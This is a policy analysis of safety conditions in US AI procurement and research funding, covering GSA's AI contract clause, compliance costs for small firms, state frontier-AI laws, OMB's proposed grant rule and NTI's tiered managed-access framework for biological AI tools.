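- **An open-weight model** has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public.
- **An open-LLM component** is free, openly licensed software that forms part of a language model system.

Requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control have replaced the rule that contractors use only American AI. Prime contractors do not have to pass these requirements on for fully open models or open-LLM components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

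GSA presumably makes this distinction because outsiders can inspect everything that went into a fully open model. Inspection makes it harder to hide a deliberate flaw, though nobody can closely read billions of training documents. The exception will probably help few contractors, because developers of the most capable downloadable models rarely publish their training data.

#### What remains of the use licence

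Will's account of the main changes in the final clause mentions neither the licence for any lawful purpose nor the ban on refusals, so it is unclear whether either survived. This matters because the clause overrides conflicting supplier policies. If the licence remains, a civilian agency that buys Claude can disregard a ban on mass surveillance in the supplier's usage policy. If GSA removed the licence without a similar replacement, there may be no conflict, and the supplier's ban would normally stand unless the agency negotiated it away.

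The government could keep the final say while still using what the developer knows. Suppliers could list the uses for which they have found a model unreliable and include the test results. An official who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to give reasons and sign to accept the risk, much as M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI in civilian agencies. This would address Anthropic's objection about reliability but not its objection about values.

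### From ideological neutrality to factual answers

The "Unbiased AI Principles" in the March draft come from a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In it, President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour what he called ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should write the principles into contracts.

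The order also called for a supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency ended the contract because the supplier had broken its terms and failed to fix the problem. GSA's March draft imposed this cost only for breaking the Unbiased AI Principles. Under that clause, a contractor would have had to pay for the removal of a politically biased model, but not for a removal prompted by the contractor leaking the agency's data.

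Supporters of the neutrality rule can fairly say that a public office should not answer citizens through an AI system with a political slant in either direction. A developer could introduce such a slant without telling the buyer. But the March draft gave no test for neutrality, and its only example of an ideological dogma was one that conservatives oppose. A supplier could have been liable for removal costs under a standard that nobody could measure in advance.

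GSA dropped most of this language, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", after several commenters objected. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

The change is smaller in practice than its wording suggests. The agency can still test for unsolicited ideological content by its own standards, and it can now suspend a model that has no performance problem. A supplier hoping to keep its federal customers will still want to know what the testers consider ideological. M-26-04 also remains in place, so an agency may add its own neutrality terms.

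### Safety, data and other aims

GSA called its June draft "Basic Safeguarding of Data", and most of the detailed duties in the final text protect data. They limit who may see government data and for what purpose. They also cover "government usage context", GSA's term for records that could reveal how an agency works. For example, if analysts in one office suddenly began asking a model about a particular port, that pattern alone might expose a planned operation.

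Other terms have little to do with data or safety. The rules on foreign control guard against hostile interference, but the March version would have excluded models from allies as well as rivals, which looks more like industrial policy. The cap on removal costs makes bidding less risky for firms.

Three terms can protect safety directly: government testing, the power to suspend a model, and the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails. Testing is the strongest because the agency doesn't have to rely on the supplier's account, but the agency isn't required to test, and one without technical staff may never do so. The power to suspend is useful only if somebody notices a problem. The notice can arrive after the change, so veterans could receive letters from a model with weaker guardrails for a week before the agency hears about it.

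The flowdown rule weakens the notice further. Nvidia, the chipmaker, argued in its comments to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final text largely follows that principle. This makes sense for privacy, since a developer that never receives the letters can't leak them. But the developer is the firm most likely to know that a new version has weaker guardrails. If it only supplied a copy of the model, it has no duty under the clause to tell anyone, and the prime contractor can't report a change it hasn't heard about. A prime contractor can close this gap with a licence agreement that requires the developer to give notice before each new version.

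## The case that conditions fall hardest on small actors

Small firms, university groups, non-profits and open-source teams complain mainly that compliance costs them nearly as much as it costs a large organisation, and that they have to answer for things only a larger company controls. For example, a large contractor may persuade a model's developer to give it notice of new versions, but a ten-person firm that uses the same model through a click-through agreement has to accept the developer's terms.

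### The arithmetic of fixed costs

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the award. A lawyer needs about as long to read a clause in a $250,000 contract as in a $10 million one. Outside evaluators run much the same tests on a protein-design model whether five academics or a drug company trained it. The burden on the recipient is therefore:

burden = fixed cost ÷ award

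A fixed cost of $100,000 is 40% of a $250,000 award, 10% of a $1 million award and 1% of a $10 million award.

Some costs are fixed per organisation and others per award. Suppose one firm holds a single $250,000 contract and another holds forty of them, worth $10 million in all. If each firm needs a $100,000 certificate that covers the whole company, the first spends 40% of its contract income on it and the second spends 1%. If each contract instead requires a $5,000 report, both firms spend 2%. Company-wide costs such as certificates and in-house lawyers therefore put small firms at a disadvantage. Costs that recur with each award, such as CEPI's risk form, take up a larger share of small awards, whoever holds them.

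Measuring a compliance cost as a share of the award can understate its effect on a business. A firm that makes a 10% profit on a $250,000 contract earns $25,000, so a $10,000 legal review takes 4% of the contract's value but 40% of the profit. A university group makes no profit on a grant, so the cost comes out of the research budget unless the funder pays for it separately.

A high burden doesn't prove that a condition is excessive, because the formula leaves out the harm that the condition might prevent.

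### Delay, legal advice and missing bids

Delay hurts small firms more because they have fewer other projects to bring in revenue. Suppose a five-person company with a monthly payroll of $60,000 must wait three months for an outside assessment before it can start a contract. If it has no other paying work, it spends $180,000 on payroll during the wait. A large contractor can move its engineers to another project while it waits.

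Firms may also need legal advice before they know whether a contract is worth having. GSA sells much of its software through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can buy from. Under its March plan, existing suppliers would have had 60 days to accept the new AI clause. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned that a company that accepted the terms without analysing them would probably lose the chance to negotiate them. Bradley sells such analysis, but the point is sound. A firm without its own lawyers might spend the 60 days finding one, when a firm that already had them could be bargaining.

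The hardest effect to observe is that some firms decide not to bid. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers of all sizes, warned in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that the March draft would reduce the number of willing vendors and raise prices. One reason was that firms would have had to track which improvements they had made with government money and which with their own, because the draft gave the government ownership of customisations.

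The SBA Office of Advocacy (2023), which speaks for small firms inside the US government, similarly predicted that the costs of a proposed rule on contractors' greenhouse gas emissions would fall disproportionately on small businesses and discourage them from entering the market. The rule never took effect, so nobody could test the prediction.

Contract awards are only weak evidence that safety conditions fall hardest on small firms. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported that GSA made the contract in October 2026 under OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals with technology companies. This fits the claim that small firms struggle to sell to the government. But the programme relies on large discounts across many agencies, which would favour big suppliers even if GSA imposed no safety conditions.

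### Vouching for a supplier

The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, under a click-through agreement that the smaller company can't negotiate. GSA's March draft would have made the smaller company responsible for the model supplier's compliance with the whole clause. For instance, the smaller company would have had to vouch that the model was American, without any practical way to check.

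A wrong assurance could be expensive. The False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages, plus a penalty for each false claim, from a company that knowingly bills it falsely. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf, and they brought 1,297 new cases in fiscal year 2025. OMB's memo M-26-04 calls compliance with the neutrality principles "material to contract eligibility and payment". The law firm Baker Botts thinks this wording would help a lawsuit under the Act.

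That danger is real but uncertain. As Baker Botts notes, the government can't make a term material just by calling it material, and courts consider what the company believed when it made the claim. A firm that honestly relied on its supplier's assurances would have a defence, though it might have to pay lawyers to present it.

Much larger companies made the same complaint about the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rules for models it doesn't control. The basic problem is therefore lack of control, which a company of any size can face. Small firms are less able to solve it because they are seldom important enough customers to win better terms.

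### What small firms told GSA

The fullest account from small suppliers is the August comment by the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for small and medium-sized software companies. It describes a typical member as having "fewer than 10 developers", no compliance staff and no in-house lawyer. For such a firm, one outside review of the subcontracting terms could cost "a meaningful share" of a contract's profit.

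The association's most concrete objection was about reporting changes. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operational integrity of the service. The association replied that almost any software change could do so, and that a modern system may undergo hundreds or thousands of changes a day, many of them automatic. A small firm would have to collect them all, and a contracting officer who didn't know the system would learn little from them.

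The association also objected to secret tests. Under the June draft, the government didn't have to reveal how it tested a model for political neutrality until it used the results to end a contract. The association accepted that publishing the exact tests would let developers build models just to pass them, but it asked for a general description of the tests when the parties signed the contract, because small businesses "often lack the robust legal departments needed to interpret vague contract requirements".

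Small firms often adapt open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. The draft banned contractors from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model, including through the choice of training data. The association said that a firm that adapts a model couldn't prove that the original developer had complied. It also feared that a famous chatbot might be exempt as a "common commercial product", while a small company's specialised medical model would have to comply.

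The association predicted that the clause, added to existing schemes, would "price many small and micro businesses out of the federal LLM market entirely". The association is an interested party, and its comment doesn't name any member that had turned down work or estimate the clause's total cost. Its objections to particular wording are stronger evidence because anyone can check them against the draft.

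*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the supplier association that had also commented in March, explained in more detail how contractors depend on AI developers. Most contractors use or integrate models that others developed. The draft clause let them show diligence by passing its terms on to the developer or getting a signed statement that the developer complied. According to the Coalition, the major developers offer only "non-negotiable" terms and don't sign statements for individual customers' contracts. The draft also restricted human access to government data without making clear that a contractor's own staff could read the model's output, which they might need to do to perform the contract.

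The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but still asked GSA to phase in the clause and to reduce "compliance burdens that could disproportionately affect small businesses" (PSC, 2026). Narrowing the clause's scope had helped only some firms. The law firm PilieroMazza found that the June duties were "far more detailed and enforceable" than before for contractors still covered.

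### Which complaints GSA met

GSA accepted many of these objections in the text now in force.

| Complaint | Final text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The clause might cover a contractor's internal use of AI | Internal tools are outside it, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise | Mostly |
| Open-source developers could inherit duties without hosting anything | Duties pass down only to firms that handle government data | Yes |
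| A famous chatbot might escape while a specialist model didn't | Chatbots are expressly covered | Yes |
| Contractors had to report every breach within 72 hours | Only material violations count | Yes |
| No language model can always be truthful | "Reasonable efforts" are enough | Yes |
| Bidders couldn't price removal costs because the cap was blank | The cap is 25% of the order | Yes |
| Adapters of open-weight models can't vouch for how others trained them | The ban on partisan judgments is gone, but foreign-control terms still apply | Partly |
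| Contractors can't make large suppliers accept the terms | Fewer suppliers count, but contractors must use "best efforts" to vet those that do | Partly |
| Firms needed a phased start | The clause became mandatory three weeks after GSA posted it | No |

The changes in scope probably help small actors most, because a firm the clause doesn't cover avoids the whole fixed cost. An open-source developer who never sees government data no longer needs a lawyer to find out what a distant prime contractor has promised.

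The 200-person company still has a problem. If its tool sends veterans' documents to the model supplier's servers, the company must pass on terms that the supplier may refuse to accept. It could run a downloadable model on its own servers, but would have to deal with the foreign-control terms for open-weight models. The duty to vet suppliers may be heavier than in the June draft, which asked only for "due diligence", as Will noted.

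*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, welcomed many improvements but said several terms could still keep companies out of the government market. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the final terms protected government data better than the drafts had. GSA's 6 November update was due to introduce the clause to Schedule suppliers, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

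### What defence suppliers pay to prove their security

The Association for Competitive Technology supported its case with figures from two older federal schemes. One is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. Under the 2024 rule that established the programme, it has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. A firm checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
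- **Level 2** covers more sensitive unclassified information and has 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, the firm assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor every three years.
- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programmes, and government assessors do the checking.

These costs are the Pentagon's forecasts for the rule, not records of what firms paid. The Association for Competitive Technology quotes the small-firm figures for Level 1 and for outside assessment at Level 2.

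| Assessment | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

These estimates fit the fixed-cost argument closely. At Level 2, replacing self-assessment with outside assessment adds $67,474 for a small firm and $68,941 for a larger one, so the extra cost barely depends on size. A small firm with $250,000 a year in defence work would spend 14% of that on outside assessment, while a larger firm with $10 million a year would spend 0.4%. At Level 1, the Pentagon expected small firms to pay more than larger ones because it assumed they would rely on outside IT providers.

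Level 3 is different because its estimates include new security engineering. The Pentagon put the one-off engineering cost at about $2.7 million for a small firm and $21.1 million for a larger one. Bigger networks need more protection, so this cost grows with the size of the firm much more than the cost of proving that the protection exists.

The Pentagon added outside assessment because it could not rely on contractors' own assurances. Contractors that handled the more sensitive information had to meet the 110 requirements from the end of 2017, but the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords. Self-assessment would cost a small firm about a third as much as outside assessment, but the audit showed that a buyer can learn little from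 it. A funder or public buyer that relies on self-assessment for AI safety also risks missing failures to comply.

### Cloud authorisation and researchers' time

The association's other example is FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use. It puts the cost at about $250,000 for a low-impact system and up to several million dollars for more sensitive ones, with yearly upkeep often above $50,000. These are unofficial estimates that the association cites from Vanta, which sells compliance software and so has a reason to emphasise how expensive compliance is. But even the lowest figure would use up an entire $250,000 contract. A small firm may be able to save money by building on a cloud service that is already authorised, though it then depends on another large supplier's terms.

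The best-known figures for research grants come from surveys of researchers' time. In 2018, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and research institutions, surveyed lead researchers on federally funded projects. On average, they reported spending about 44% of their research time on administrative and related requirements, up from about 42% in 2005 and 2012.

The figure is based on researchers' own estimates, and people who resent paperwork may have been keener to reply. It also includes time spent applying for grants and managing budgets, so it doesn't show how much time safety conditions take. It does show how little research time is left for a new condition to cut into. If a researcher already spends 44 of every 100 hours on administration, another 10 hours of safety paperwork would cut active research by 18%, from 56 hours to 46. A large laboratory might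 give that paperwork to a project manager, but in a small group the lead researcher may have to do it.

### Work a careful supplier would do anyway

Supporters of conditions reply that recipients overstate the cost of compliance by including work that a careful supplier already does, such as testing its model, knowing which companies see its customers' data and telling customers when something goes wrong. Suppose a firm with a $250,000 contract spends $100,000 on meeting the conditions but would have spent $60,000 of that on testing anyway. The conditions then add $40,000, which is 16% of the contract rather than 40%.

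The Pentagon reasoned similarly about CMMC. Its cost estimates for Levels 1 and 2 exclude the security measures themselves because existing contract terms already required them. A small firm that had neglected those measures would pay well over $104,670, but much of the excess would be for work it had already promised to do.

Industry's own comments give the reply some support. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to accept evidence that model suppliers already have, such as SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a company's controls, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Suppliers with these documents have already paid for part of the checking. But the documents mainly cover data security and don't show whether a model flags honest claimants as frauds, so the supplier may still have to test for that.

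The reply is less convincing for very small teams. Four engineers who share a room can test a model thoroughly and write little down. Formal records may help a later buyer, but the engineers have to spend time on documents they would not otherwise have written. Even a careful small firm also lacks the bargaining power to make a model developer sign a statement.

Even work that a firm ought to do costs money, which a small firm may not have when the contract starts. But a condition can also help a careful small firm, because without one, a rival that skips the testing can offer a lower price. The condition removes that advantage only if the buyer checks that the testing was done, since a careless rival can sign the same promise and still skip it.

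## The case for putting safety duties in law instead

Some critics want legislatures to set the safety rules for AI, because a careless firm can avoid a contract's safety terms by selling only to private customers. A statute could apply to the firm regardless of who its customers are. These critics add that the officials who write conditions often lack the skill to judge AI, and that a new administration can rewrite the conditions without the legislature's approval.

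### Public buyers as regulators

Sanchez-Graells (2023, *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*) argues that "regulation by contract", the use of purchasing terms to control AI, rests on two assumptions that often fail for AI: that the buyer is in a stronger position than the supplier, and that the buyer writes the rules.

A public purchasing officer has to restrain colleagues as well as the supplier. In the example of the housing-benefit fraud tool, the city's officer would have to stop the supplier from overstating the tool's accuracy and the benefits office from trusting it too much. But purchasing officers seldom have authority over the departments they buy for. They also rarely have their own technical standards, so they rely on standards that industry largely wrote and on suppliers' assessments of their own products.

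Sanchez-Graells finds problems at each stage of a purchase under EU law. Before the tender, a buyer can ask suppliers what is possible, but they have little reason to reveal much. The buyer can exclude a firm for past misconduct, but it must judge the firm itself rather than adopt another buyer's findings. It can ask for a system that explains its decisions, but it must then define a good explanation, and experts still disagree about what that is. It can put safety duties into the contract, but under EU case law it can't assess compliance with them when choosing the winner. Bidders only have to promise to comply, so the contract may go to "the best liar". If the winner breaks its promise, the buyer may have little more than a claim for money, and by then its staff may depend on the system.

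These are legal arguments, and they don't measure how often such contracts fail. A buyer that tests the product on its own records, as the city could with old benefit claims, relies less on the bidder's honesty. The UK has also had some good experience using procurement for goals such as environmental protection, according to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. But a buyer can check a recycled-paper label more easily than a claim that a model treats all claimants fairly.

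Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority to take over this task from public buyers. It would approve technical standards, or write them where no suitable ones existed, and public bodies would need its permission to adopt AI. Its rules would bind both the public body and the supplier. He concedes that the authority is open to many objections, including about its accountability, but replies that most of them apply equally to public buyers doing the same job. The authority would also need only one team of experts, while thousands of towns can't each hire their own.

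*Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement* argues that not every statute would be adequate, since even the EU's AI Act leaves public bodies exposed to capture by the industry. A law requiring buyers to follow the industry's standards would make those standards compulsory without improving them.

### How AI enters city government without a tender

The best evidence on buyers' skills comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers checked them against purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

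A full competitive purchase gives a city several chances to ask about safety. The city publishes its requirements, a committee scores the bids, and the two sides negotiate a contract. Much of the AI in these cities skipped some or all of these steps, by three main routes:

- **Small purchases.** Employees can buy anything below a set price with a city purchasing card. Many AI tools are cheap or free, and one city's generative AI pilot cost $5.
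- **Donations.** Companies, foundations and universities sometimes give cities AI. Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.
- **Borrowed contracts.** Cities that join another government's contract often don't renegotiate it to add terms on AI.

One procurement director said that price limits are meant to identify the riskiest projects by their dollar value. That works badly for AI, because a free tool can do serious harm. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information or confidential city business. An IT leader there said the department knew little about purchases below the limit.

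Even when a city holds a competition, its staff may not know what to ask. Several interviewees said suppliers left out basic information unless someone requested it. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the supplier. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and some employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One contract allowed the city at most five support calls.

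The sample is small, and the researchers found it through their own contacts. It leans towards large cities, so it may understate the problem in small towns, and it can't show how common each route is. But the Federation of American Scientists' findings on state contracts support the same conclusion.

The interviews support part of the case for legislation. A contract clause can't govern a tool that an employee signed up for without a negotiated contract, such as a free chatbot, but a law binding developers could. But cities can close some of this gap without waiting for a national law. Three of the seven had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, and one city sent even donations through a central review. Such reviews can cover free tools because they depend on the use of AI rather than its price.

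### New presidents, new rules

Federal policy shows how quickly conditions can change. In October 2023 President Biden ordered OMB to set minimum safeguards for the government's own use of AI. *Some thoughts on the US' Executive Order* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) described the draft policy that followed. For AI that affected people's rights, the draft required agencies to reduce discrimination and consult the groups affected. Where practicable, agencies also had to notify people harmed by the AI and let people opt out. OMB kept these duties in the final memo of March 2024 and issued a second memo, on purchasing, later that year.

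President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced both memos with M-25-21 and M-25-22. Congress did not vote on the old memos or the new ones. The new minimum practices still include testing, impact assessments and human oversight, but not a separate duty to reduce discrimination or to notify people whom the AI has harmed. The compliance deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

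The reversal was partial, because much of the structure remained. For example, the chief AI officer could still waive safeguards. That power had worried Sanchez-Graells in the draft because he couldn't tell on what grounds OMB might object.

Supporters of executive control can reply that voters chose a new president and should get new policies. That is a good reason to let a president change priorities, but the changes make planning difficult. A supplier that built a system in 2024 for notifying people could find a year later that its federal customers no longer had to use it. A single official can also change the terms for a whole department, as the Secretary of War did when he ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts.

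### The 2026 proposal for all federal grants

The White House wants similar freedom over grants. The government-wide rules for managing grants are in part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026, OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) proposed to turn these rules, which OMB had called guidance, into binding regulation and to give political appointees more power over awards.

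Senior appointees would review discretionary grants, where an agency chooses the recipients, before the agency issued them. According to the Congressional Research Service, these grants would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. Scientists could still review proposals, but their views would be advisory.

Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* traces the proposal's wider termination power to a 2025 executive order, which called for all discretionary grants to allow "termination for convenience". The phrase comes from government contracting, where an agency can often end a contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The proposed rule would override conflicting agency regulations unless a statute required them. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026)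 adds that recipients would have narrower rights of appeal.

OMB also wants agencies to be able to add or remove conditions during a project. An agency could do this without the recipient's agreement only if the change was based on listed risk factors, such as the recipient's record, and it would have to act within 15 days of deciding. An agency could also impose conditions on a whole programme if its risks rose.

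These powers could help or hurt AI safety. If researchers discovered that a type of protein-design model was more dangerous than expected, an agency might use the programme-wide power to make every team it funds restrict access to such models. An appointee could also stop a hazardous project that scientific reviewers liked, and OMB's examples of bad spending include laboratories doing gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. But an appointee could turn down an AI safety project because it didn't serve the president's priorities. If an agency cancelled a grant that paid for managed access, the researchers would have to find other money to keep the checks running.

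#### The defence

OMB argues that grant spending grew much faster than oversight, and that the previous administration used grants for ideological ends. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report on a sample of more than 3,000 National Science Foundation grants. The committee classed over a tenth of them, worth more than $2 billion, as "questionable" projects promoting diversity policies or neo-Marxist ideas. That figure depends heavily on what the committee chose to call questionable. OMB argues more convincingly that applicants would have fair notice, because they would see the terms in advance and could decline the money.

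Some conservatives also distrust peer review. Jonathan Butcher of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) that it is "deeply in need of reform".

#### The objections

OMB received 496,769 comments on the proposal. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication, used AI to sort about 51,000 of them and found that 94% were opposed. Advocacy groups organised opposition, so the comments aren't a representative sample of public opinion, but the critics came from both parties. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, warned that the rule would burden small and rural communities and conflict with Congress's control of spending. Senate Democrats made a similar complaint about Congress's role.

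The law firm Arnold & Porter doubted that OMB has the power to issue binding rules for grants rather than just guidance. Research!America, which lobbies for medical research, objected to cancelling projects midway because patients in a clinical trial may already have taken risks for the research. AIBS pointed out that OMB had admitted it couldn't quantify the cost of the changes.

#### Where it stands

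Congress has frozen the proposal and any substantially similar rule through 11 December 2026, and the existing guidance stays in force in the meantime. The freeze is part of a stopgap law that the Senate passed by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

The freeze names OMB, and individual agencies have acted differently. The National Science Foundation removed from its draft guidance the provisions based solely on OMB's proposal. Other agencies, according to AIBS, are adding parts of the rule to their policies. Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants*, reports that the Education Department has its own new rules for ending grants. In 2025, the department ended more than $2 billion in grants under the old rules, and courts often objected.

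The episode partly supports putting safety duties in law, because OMB proposed the rule alone and Congress was able to stop it in about three months. But Congress stopped it for only 100 days, and a grant for a risky AI project may run for five years.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each put safety duties on the largest AI developers into statute.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

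New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

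These laws apply whether a customer pays for the model or uses it for free, and a federal agency's chief AI officer can't waive them. The Illinois audits also reduce reliance on what the developer says about itself.

However, the fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine. Losing the right to bid for federal contracts could cost it far more.

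### What these laws leave out

The state laws would make little difference in the examples discussed so far. The antigen researchers fall far below the thresholds, although they plan to publish a biological model that nobody could withdraw after release. The firm selling the fraud tool is probably also too small to be covered. Even if a large developer supplied the underlying model, a framework for catastrophic risks wouldn't limit how many honest claimants the city investigates.

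Fixed costs give legislators a good reason to exempt small developers. But revenue and computing power are rough measures of danger, and a computing threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions each year, but the legislature still has to adopt them. A funder, by contrast, can require safeguards for a single risky project, whatever its size.

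Law is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and after this year's delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, more than six years later. The General Services Administration took about seven months to bring its AI clause from first draft into force. Statutes can be changed too, as the AI Act's delay shows, but this usually requires a recorded vote.

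Legislation does not solve the shortage of expertise either. A legal duty can be as vague as a purchasing condition, and somebody still has to judge whether a developer's tests are good enough. The authority that Sanchez-Graells proposes would have to compete with AI companies for the same scarce specialists.

A legislature can combine the two approaches by requiring agencies to attach certain conditions and letting the agencies set the details. For example, Congress could require every agency that funds biological AI tools to review the tools' potential for misuse before release. A new president could then change how the review works but couldn't abolish it without Congress.

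In 1966 the US Public Health Service began to fund research on human subjects only if a committee had reviewed it. After eight years of experience with that condition, Congress wrote review boards into the National Research Act of 1974. The Act made review much harder to withdraw as a requirement, but the requirement still applied only to institutions that sought federal money.

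## Can risk be graded well enough to scale conditions?

A legislature can exempt every developer below some threshold of revenue or computing power and accept that the line is crude. A funder or public buyer that promises proportionate conditions needs a finer grade of risk, because the grade determines whether a team fills in one form or pays for an outside evaluation. How accurate the grade must be depends on what it leads to. Funders and buyers can tolerate many false alarms if a high grade only leads to a second reading, but nobody can correct a mistaken low grade after it has let a team publish a model's weights.

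Funders and public buyers can grade risk by what a tool can do, who may use it, where people will use it, or how much computing power went into it. Public buyers mostly grade the place of use, as Canada does with its four impact levels. This suits them because an official usually knows whether the software will rank benefit claims or write up minutes. A funder whose grantee will publish a model has to grade the tool itself, since nobody can list all the places where strangers will use it.

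Even specialists find capability hard to grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that general-purpose models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure. Biological tools have had less attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of whether AI increases biological risk were still "nascent". *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) still found little published work that directly measured the dangerous abilities of biological models. Aharony points out that a catalogue can record a model's size and whether its weights are public without showing what the model enables people to do. For now, most graders have to judge a tool from its description.

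### NTI's four levels

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, January 2026) has the most detailed scheme for funders to borrow. It grades the tool first, then sets the checks that a user must pass. The checks also depend on whether the user gets the full model (its code, training data and weights) or can only send requests to it on someone else's server.

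| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
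| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Three factors can raise a tool's level on the scale: its developers used new experimental data that others don't have, it can produce designs unlike anything on record, or it works across many kinds of organism. NTI gives no formula for combining these factors, and its own examples don't consistently rank broader models higher. The level 2 model works across much of life, while the level 3 model probably works for only one type of virus.

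Above level 1, hosting a model lowers the user checks by one level. A developer can't control what people do with a downloaded model, but a host can screen and count requests, and apply stricter checks to a user who suddenly sends thousands. It can also refuse requests or close accounts. Hosting also opens the tool to scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run it themselves. Google DeepMind already works this way with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an interface, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

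Each level of user check adds to the one before. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with an interest in such tools. A user who must also show a reason needs stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or a government identity document, and some connection to science, such as publications or an employer in the field. To check a specific project, the host reads the grant documents or project plans and may contact a colleague who knows the work. Synthetic DNA companies often ask for more than this when a customer orders a risky sequence, including a biosafety officer's signature.

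None of these checks can reveal what a user intends. They also favour people at famous institutions, and several of the experts NTI consulted wanted flexible criteria for users from newer or poorer ones. One pointed out that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts.

The framework is based on expert opinion rather than a trial. Carter and Butchello interviewed six developers and funders about managed access, then 15 people about a first version of the framework, and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. They did not have several raters grade the same tools, nor did they test whether the user checks would keep out an impostor. They acknowledge that there is no established best practice for assigning risk levels and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment.

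### The Global Risk Index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, graded existing biological AI tools in their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. They found more than 1,100 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones to assess. They scored each tool on its capabilities that could be misused and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores into one grade.

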